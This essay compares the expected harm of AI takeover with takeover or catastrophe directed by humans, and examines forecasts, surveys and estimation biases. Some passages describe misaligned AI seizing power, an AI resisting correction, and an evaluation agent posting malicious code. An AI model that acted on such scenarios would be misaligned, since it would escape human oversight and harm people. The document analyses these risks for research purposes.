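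In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson makes the fullest case that human rule could be worse than AI rule. He first compares an ordinary person with an ordinary AI system. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty when these were advantageous, and everyday life still sometimes does. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI system and can watch its actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than anyone can watch a child. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

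Neither a human nor an AI that seized the world would be typical of its kind. An AI takeover would show that alignment had failed, but Davidson thinks the main failure might be in teaching the AI to accept correction, and that it could still value much of what people value. The human ruler would probably score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals might ignore people or clear them out of the way, but it would have no reason to torment them. Davidson also expects a ruling AI to make fewer enormous mistakes than a human ruler, though he admits that a human who took AI's advice could do equally well.

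Davidson leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but he gave several reasons why it might be worse. AI values are much harder to predict than human ones. Future systems may also learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, such as software projects, which reward getting things done more than kindness. An AI trained that way might fill the universe with something almost worthless to people. Like Alexander, he also thought a human ruler might behave better once secure, because some bad behaviour is only a means to power.

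Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong in January 2025, and many readers there disagreed with him. One said the post's own arguments suggested that human takeover would be better on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expected companies to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder.

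If Hubinger is right, the probability and severity of AI takeover are linked. Easy alignment shifts the risk from AI takeover towards human takeover, and also means that an AI that did take over would probably have fairly decent values. Someone who becomes more optimistic about alignment should then shift their concern towards human takeover for both reasons. Multiplying an optimist's probability estimate for AI takeover by a pessimist's severity estimate gives an expected loss that neither would accept.

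Another reader thought AI far more likely than humans to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A second replied that dictators have always depended on other people, so we don't know whether one would kill everyone if he could. In this reader's view, Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if machines could have replaced all the people he needed to fight and work for him. The first answered that what people want, beyond food and shelter, mostly involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. The second suspected that AI companions would satisfy a dictator just as well. The first also thought a few powerless survivors would be much better than none, because a terrible regime might end but extinction is permanent. The second disagreed.

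A tyrant could also do something worse than kill everyone. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss futures that contain severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Such a future could be worse than an empty one, so the share of value lost can exceed 100%. Suppose 95% of human takeovers would cost a tenth of the future's value, but 5% would create so much suffering that the loss is twenty times as bad as extinction:

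(0.95 × 10%) + (0.05 × 2,000%) = 109.5%.

On these invented numbers, human takeover is worse on average than extinction, although 19 out of 20 dictators would do fairly little damage. A judgement about which kind of takeover is worse may depend mostly on a few extreme cases that nobody can estimate well.

How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on moral theory. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that misaligned AI isn't clearly worse than the alternatives from a total utilitarian perspective, which adds up all welfare, whether humans or machines experience it. Someone who thinks the future should belong to humans would consider the same takeover a much greater loss.

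### Where an extra researcher would help most

Which risk an additional researcher should work on depends on how much they could reduce the expected loss, which even a reliable estimate of that loss wouldn't show. The possible reduction depends partly on how many people already work on the risk. Davidson's argument for working on coups relied on far fewer people working on them than on AI takeover. MacAskill guessed that, among effective altruists and people who work on AI safety, AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as extreme concentration of human power.

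Suppose an extra researcher's value is proportional to the expected loss from a problem divided by the effort already going into it. If human takeover is as likely as AI takeover and a tenth as bad, but AI takeover gets ten times the effort, an extra researcher is equally valuable on either problem. If AI takeover gets a hundred times the effort, an extra researcher is ten times as valuable on human takeover. This rule is crude because it assumes that the two problems are equally easy to make progress on.

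Hutchinson, a longtermist who gives great weight to the far future, noticed other longtermists shifting their focus from AI takeover to concentration of power. She saw some good reasons for the shift: alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, more people are working on it, and American government is in a worse state than she might have expected. But she thinks the effects of most actions fade over the centuries, and that preventing extinction is an unusually clear exception. A dictatorship might collapse anyway, though she notes that AI could make a dictator immortal. One commenter replied that preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if humanity later becomes safe from it, and that if spreading through space provides that safety, it could also preserve a political system. Hutchinson remained unsure, but was inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more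 priority than she used to.

The same shift appears in a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from the 59 who agreed to share them. Its only question about risk was the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. These figures don't divide the risk between AI takeover and human-directed harm, and it isn't clear whether they include a world dictatorship, in which one person holds power and nearly everyone else is powerless. Respondents also disagreed about whether disempowerment includes a future that AI runs according to human values.

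In a separate question, respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards less. This lean came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

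These scores are judgements about where additional money and researchers should go. An attendee could think AI takeover ten times as likely as human takeover, and worse, and still want more work on human takeover because so few people work on it. Two respondents gave reasons other than probability for their answers. One wrote that all the problems deserved more support and that the answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it.

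One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them memos by prominent members of the group that promoted work on human takeover, and then polled them. The critic thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also offered a simpler explanation for the −0.14. Some attendees may have asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another. Another commenter listed groups with different views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

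Ollie Rodriguez, who replied for the organisers, agreed that they had selected people who worry about existential risk, that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But he thought many had formed their views earlier, and that many had probably answered before engaging with the memos, though he didn't have full data on this. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and those arguing for more attention to the risks from aligned AI did well. The votes suggest that attendees were genuinely interested in these arguments, although the ranking also brought those memos more readers. Comparing early and late answers would help show how much the memos influenced them.

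MacAskill ran his own poll at the same summit and reported it that May in his reply to Hutchinson. He asked people to rank problems by priority, as if assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biorisk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond might not be typical. The rankings show where respondents would send one more person, so they don't give a ratio of probabilities either. Both polls drew on the same group of attendees, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

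## How far the numbers can be trusted

The forecasters put little weight on their exact numbers. Christiano wrote in his 2023 post that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes he has learned something in between, but usually his belief has drifted and the number expresses it imprecisely. He advised readers not to defer to his 15% for takeover by human-built AI, and "definitely" not to any of his other figures, because he had thought about those questions only a bit in passing.

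The second warning matters more for a ratio, because the 2.4 to 1 calculated from his figures divides his estimate for takeover, which is at least close to his day job, by his 9% for war, terrorism and similar causes, which are not. The daily drift in his estimates probably distorts the ratio less. He wrote all the figures down together, so a gloomy mood would have raised both, and the effect would have largely cancelled out. That doesn't happen when the takeover figure comes from one person and the coup figure from another.

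### A factor of three on each side

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. A ratio of two such estimates could be off by a factor of nine if one is too high and the other too low. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover 10% and human-directed catastrophe 2%, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the better figures are 3.3% and 6%, the ratio is about 1 to 2. If they are 30% and 0.67%, it is 45 to 1.

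| Stated ratio | Both errors favour human direction | Range if the errors are independent | Both errors favour takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 4.5 | 1 to 2.4, up to 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 1 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 1, up to 24 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1, up to 47 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The outer columns multiply or divide the ratio by nine. The middle column uses a smaller factor, 3^√2 or about 4.7, because independent errors seldom both reach their limits in opposite directions. Takeover stays ahead in the worst case only if the stated ratio exceeds 9 to 1. With the same margins, Christiano's 2.4 to 1 could be as low as 1 to 3.7 or as high as 22 to 1.

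In practice, errors in the two estimates are unlikely to be independent. A forecaster who is too sure that powerful AI will arrive overestimates both risks by the same factor, which doesn't change the ratio. A forecaster who misjudges whether people will be able to control it overestimates one risk and underestimates the other, which pushes the ratio towards the outer columns.

Ord's margin of a factor of three may also be too narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird found it surprisingly precise for the subject and thought that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might still be appropriate. He added that a risk estimated at 1 in 10 can't be a hundred times higher, though it could be a hundred times lower. Takeover usually gets the largest estimate in a split, so that estimate has more room to fall than to rise. A commenter took Ord's margin to mean that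 new information was unlikely to change Ord's own estimates by more than a factor of three.

Experts in other fields have given ranges that were much too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people gave a range they thought 98% likely to contain the true value of an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20–50% of the time, instead of 2%. In another case, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of being right. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers' ranges had been independent and each had really had a 50% chance of being right, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries.

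People can also get a ratio wrong even when the statistics exist. The same psychologists found that people judged accidents to kill about as many Americans as diseases do, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents are more dramatic and easier to remember. A robot uprising and a dictator with a drone army are both easy to picture, so it is hard to say which risk this bias would inflate more.

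### Longer lists, larger totals

How a forecaster divides up the possibilities can also change the numbers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 by showing students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asking them to estimate how many of 100 such failures were due to each one. One group of 93 saw six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a category for all other problems. A group of 29 saw only the battery, fuel and engine, so their "all other problems" category also had to cover the starting system, ignition and mischief. The researchers then repeated the test with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

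| | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up the shares that people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the three missing causes. The students made 16% of the adjustment they should have made, and the mechanics 41% (both calculated). Most of the missing share went to the causes the diagram still named. The students' estimate for the battery, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

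Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh given that the mechanics did more than twice as well. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who know more about a subject are less biased by a shortened diagram but still don't adjust completely.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out the parts of a hypothesis, which they called unpacking it, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. The judged probabilities tend to add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but to more than 100% when there are more. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies,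 though the students with the car diagram were estimating frequencies and still made large errors.

A 2012 experiment came closer to what forecasters do. Researchers gave 32 men with experience of planning searches a fictional missing-person case. Some first considered five ways the person could have left the search area, and others first considered ways he could still be inside it. The first group then gave a higher probability that he had left.

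Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance and human-directed catastrophe 5%. If she is instead asked about five kinds of misuse, she gives 3% to a coup, 2% to war, 2% to an engineered plague, 1% to a cyberattack and 1% to a permanent surveillance state. Her human-directed total is now 9%, and her ratio of takeover to human-directed risk has fallen from 2 to 1 to 1.1 to 1 without any new evidence. The second answer might be better, since she may have overlooked real dangers the first time. But she considered separate scenarios only for human-directed catastrophe, and considering five kinds of takeover might have raised the takeover figure just as much.

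The published splits are uneven in this way. Christiano divides takeover in two but puts war and terrorism in a single category. Ord's table has no line for the misuse of AI, so it resembles the shortened diagram. If he adjusted about as well as the mechanics did, he would have included less than half of the missing risk under "other anthropogenic risks", and his figures would understate the human-directed side.

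No standard correction exists for the unpacking effect. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) still describes the effect as robust, but in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which the probabilities people assign to the parts add up to less than 100%.

Carlsmith's critics thought that his chain of steps biased his estimate downwards. Jenner, commenting on a survey that used a similar chain, noted that many people answer close to 50%, or don't really assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets very different totals from a six-step chain and from a list of six independent routes to disaster:

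Chain: 0.5^6 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

List: 1 − 0.5^6 = 0.984, or 98.4%.

Dividing a takeover figure from a chain by a misuse figure from a list would make takeover look too small, because the chain understates takeover and the list overstates misuse. Nobody makes exactly that comparison.

### Researchers divide an assumed catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance. They got 75 replies. They asked each researcher to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

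- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose theirs permanently.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure rather than what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI bring about or worsen a war between humans, which does the damage.
- One or more people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

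The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios (means 15–18%) and 20% for "other" (mean 25%). The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI.

Means can be added, so they allow a rough ratio. The three misalignment scenarios total 45–54% and war and misuse total 30–36%, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 (calculated). That nearly matches the number of scenarios on each side, three to two. If the third scenario belongs in the remainder, because no AI has to seize power in it, each side has two scenarios and the ratio is about 1 to 1. The researchers may have found all five scenarios about equally likely on average, but the car experiment suggests that the same people could have given quite different totals if the questionnaire had listed one takeover scenario and four kinds of misuse.

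Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. A typical answer was 9–18 percentage points away from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents were not confident in their answers either, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die).

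The method has an advantage over individual splits because respondents all assumed a catastrophe, so disagreement about how likely one is couldn't affect the shares, and they all read the same definitions. Christiano's 22 points for takeover are 48% of his 46-point total, very near the survey's median of 50%. But the survey's numbers come without reasons, and its scenarios overlapped, since a war can end with AI in charge. In the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on another forum, the organisers called the results only "signposts" to what people found plausible.

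The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for the single-hostile-system scenario since entering the field. No later survey of comparable size seems to have repeated it. Clarke pointed out in 2022 that the large surveys of AI researchers asked about very bad outcomes overall but not about detailed scenarios, and the 2026 summit survey asked a single combined question.

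### Does the top danger owe its place to error?

In June 2026 the blogger titotal argued in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that ranking existential risks exaggerates whichever risk ranks highest. The argument applies a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, error has probably helped to raise it.

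Suppose two dangers each have a true probability of 5%, and each estimate is equally likely to be triple the true value or a third of it. The four possible pairs of estimates are 15% and 15%, 15% and 1.7%, 1.7% and 15%, and 1.7% and 1.7%. The higher estimate is 15% in three of the four pairs. In two of the four, one danger looks nine times as likely as the other, although they are equally likely.

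titotal's model is much more extreme. It draws 100 threats from a distribution in which small risks are far more common than large ones, with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. It then multiplies each by a random error, large enough that about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100. Over thousands of runs, the top threat's estimate was typically about 60,000 times too high. In one run a threat that looked like a 6.64% risk really had a probability of 0.00002%. Ranking only 10 threats reduced the typical exaggeration to about a thousandfold.

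Several readers thought the conclusion came from the model's assumptions. dan.pandori objected that the range of true risks in the model was too narrow and the errors were too large. titotal reran it with a wider range and smaller errors, and the top estimate was still typically more than 100 times too high. Jack_S objected that the model excludes nearly all large risks by assumption and includes no way for anyone to learn from evidence. That seems right. With titotal's original settings, only about one run in 10,000 would contain any threat with a true probability above 10% (calculated), so a 10% estimate could hardly ever be correct in the model.

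We can therefore learn little about AI from the 50,000 in the title, but the effect is real, and it could change the ratio as well as the totals. If error has inflated the estimates of every AI risk by the same factor, for instance because people overrate the technology, the totals should fall and the ratio should stay the same. But if takeover became the main worry because it happened to get the highest of several uncertain estimates, its estimate needs a larger correction than the others, which would change the ratio.

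The uncertainty of each estimate also matters. When titotal gave the estimates for half the threats larger errors than the rest, the top-ranked threat in that half appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top-ranked threat in the other half, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. AI takeover has no precedent, while coups, wars and terrorist attacks have a long record, so this result suggests cutting the takeover estimate more. For illustration, cutting takeover from 10% to 1% and human-directed catastrophe from 5% to 2.5% would change the ratio of takeover to human-directed risk from 2:1 to 1:2.5. However, the events on record are much smaller than the catastrophes being estimated. No coup has ever become worldwide and permanent, so an estimate of the risk of such a coup may be nearly as speculative as one for takeover.

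Another reader, Daniel_Friedrich, had trouble applying the correction because he doesn't think of AI risk as one number. He gave a 20% chance to an AI with arbitrary goals turning everything into computing hardware, and separate, unstated chances to an AI dictatorship and to terrorism or war. He couldn't tell which of these estimates to reduce. Any forecaster who splits the risk has to decide this, unlike one who gives only a total.

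### Agreement among people who read one another

The agreement between Christiano's 22%, Alexander's 20% and Ord's 1 in 5 is weaker evidence than it would be if the three men had reached their figures separately, because they belong to a small field whose members have read the same books and posts. Aird said that just knowing Ord's estimates moved his own quite significantly towards them. Two of the survey's three misalignment scenarios came from an essay by Christiano, so the survey's agreement with his split is also weaker evidence.

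A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is worth only as much as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. For four forecasters with an assumed correlation of 0.8:

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 1.2.

Nobody has measured the real correlation, but titotal thinks it is high. In titotal's account, early worries about AI passed from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to effective altruists and to Ord, who had worked alongside Bostrom, and people with low estimates may have left organisations where everyone else's were high. Jack_S replied that Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics came to similar worries from quite different backgrounds. That is reasonable evidence that AI is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the ratio, because Hinton's 10–20%, for example,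 isn't divided by cause.

Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. titotal cites a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. If discussion changes so few minds, the members of a group that agrees may have already shared the same view before they met.

The commenter who put takeover at 24%, close to Christiano's 22%, guessed that their numbers were similar mostly because explicit probabilities carry so little information on this subject. People who are worried but unsure may all settle on something like 20%.

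### What anyone could score

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on these forecasts at all. Weather forecasters earn trust by being right about thousands of days, but a forecast of AI takeover can be checked against only one outcome. If a takeover happens, there may be nobody able to check it.

A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whose estimate is better. In September 2026 Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control within a year. If it doesn't happen, he will have given the actual outcome a 96% chance and a sceptic who said 0.1% will have given it 99.9%, so the result will favour the sceptic by only 1.04 to 1. Ten such years would favour the same sceptic over Shlegeris's 35% by about 1.5 to 1.

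Smaller events would give results sooner. Forecasters could put probabilities on questions like these, each with a deadline and a named judge:

- Will an AI agent run outside its developer's control for a month, with nobody able to shut it down?
- Will an attack kill more than 100 people after AI gave the attackers help they couldn't have got elsewhere?
- Will a coup succeed anywhere in which AI systems did work that soldiers or officials had refused to do?

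The first would have to exclude safety evaluations, such as the one in which an agent posted malicious code on GitHub. The third might take longest to produce results. Davidson's count of past military coups averages about four a year, but a forecaster who predicts ordinary coups well can still know little about ones that depend on AI.

The same difficulty affects every question on the list. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only for AI as it is now. A commenter on Aird's post suggested testing forecasters on several kinds of event to see how well accuracy on one kind carries over to another. This would at least show which forecasters are accurate across the kinds tested, but not whether they would also be accurate about the end of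 civilisation.

Forecasters could narrow the gap by saying in advance what a smaller event would do to their split. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an uncontrolled agent of the kind described above by the end of 2028. She puts takeover at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, which makes her present figure 14%:

(0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.14.

If her figure for human-directed catastrophe is 10% either way, her ratio is 1.4 to 1 now and should be either 3 to 1 or 1 to 1 by 2029. The result would help to score only her 20% forecast. Her takeover estimates of 30% and 10% would still be judgements, but she would have committed to them before knowing which would apply.
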